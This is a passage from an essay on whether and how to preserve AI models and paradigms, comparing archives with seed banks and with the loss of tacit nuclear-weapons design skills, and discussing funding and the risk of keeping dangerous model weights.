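Frozen seeds also stop adapting, while pests and the climate continue to change. An archived AI model would likewise contain no information about events after its training and might have no defence against newer attacks. Weiss recommended conserving seeds of neglected crops together with traditional peoples' knowledge of plants and of farming in harsh climates.

Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot fully write it down, as with riding a bicycle. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, argue that designing nuclear weapons also depends on tacit knowledge. If the people who have it die without teaching anyone, later designers will have to relearn it by trial and error.

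The first atomic bomb's designers underestimated how much practical skill they would need. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought in 1942 that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of designing the bomb. Three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

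Detailed instructions did not make the American plutonium bomb quick to copy. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a full description of the bomb. Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American project.

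These cases are suggestive but do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie acknowledges that both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Scientists in later programmes knew that a bomb was possible and could draw on skills from related industries. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made the step faster than the Americans had. People can therefore recover some lost technologies faster than their inventors developed them.

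An archive should work better for software than for bombs, because a computer can copy and run a program exactly. Running an old model may require little more than compatible hardware. Improving it or training a new one also requires judgement about which data to discard and when a training run is going wrong, as well as knowledge of which promising ideas have already failed. Developers could record some of this, but they seldom describe their failures in enough detail for strangers to learn from them.

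An untested archive may also create false confidence. Veterans of the American weapons laboratories told MacKenzie and Spinardi that during a pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958, staff came to trust their computer calculations more, especially as senior colleagues left. A later test showed that the calculations had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on the weapons. An AI archive's custodians could guard against this by asking people who had never worked on a system to run and retrain it every few years using only the archive, much as seed banks test whether stored seeds still germinate.

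Even a complete record is only part of a working technology. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, which disarmament would have to unravel. Keeping an AI paradigm ready for use would mean maintaining a similar network, including suppliers, university courses and jobs that talented people want.

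### Who should pay

Baumgärtner and Quaas find that a landowner who protects biodiversity gains some insurance but also benefits other users of the ecosystem, who pay nothing. The same problem arises in AI, where inventors also have a weak incentive to work on alternatives. If the research programme is worth $100,000 to each of 300 firms, it is worth $30 million to them together, but no single firm would pay the $20 million it costs.

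Greater fear of a failure would not necessarily reduce the loss that comes from leaving the work of protection to others. In Baumgärtner and Quaas's model, individual users do more to protect themselves when uncertainty is greater or when they dislike risk more, but that loss can either rise or fall.

Governments could fund preservation from taxes or charge the firms that depend most on the dominant technology. They could also borrow, so that the later generations who inherit the option repay part of its cost, although they would have no say in what was bought. Weiss adds that people who cannot meet their own basic needs cannot be expected to fulfil duties to the future. This is a reason for rich countries and companies to pay most of the cost.

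### Options that are dangerous to leave

Some technologies may be better lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe the loss of bomb-making skills as an opportunity for disarmament, because rebuilding an arsenal would take longer and other countries would have more time to notice.

An extra option cannot hurt a person who is free to ignore it, but it can hurt a later generation, because a single member may be able to use a dangerous technology against everyone else's wishes (a weakest-link harm). In the earlier example, keeping the research programme was worth 20 million dollars after its costs. If preserving it also created a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident costing 20 billion dollars, the expected loss of 20 million would cancel that benefit.

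The danger varies with the technology and with the form of preservation. A rule-based program that checks tax returns is unlikely to threaten anyone. The stored weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon are a target for thieves, and they are more useful to a thief if the model is easy to run.

Deleting or publishing such a model is irreversible. A secure archive would keep both options open, but its custodians would have to prevent theft for decades and choose trustworthy successors. If they couldn't, it might be better to delete the weights and keep only the research that would help people recognise and defend against a similar system. Restarting the technology would then be expensive for later generations, which in this case would be an advantage.
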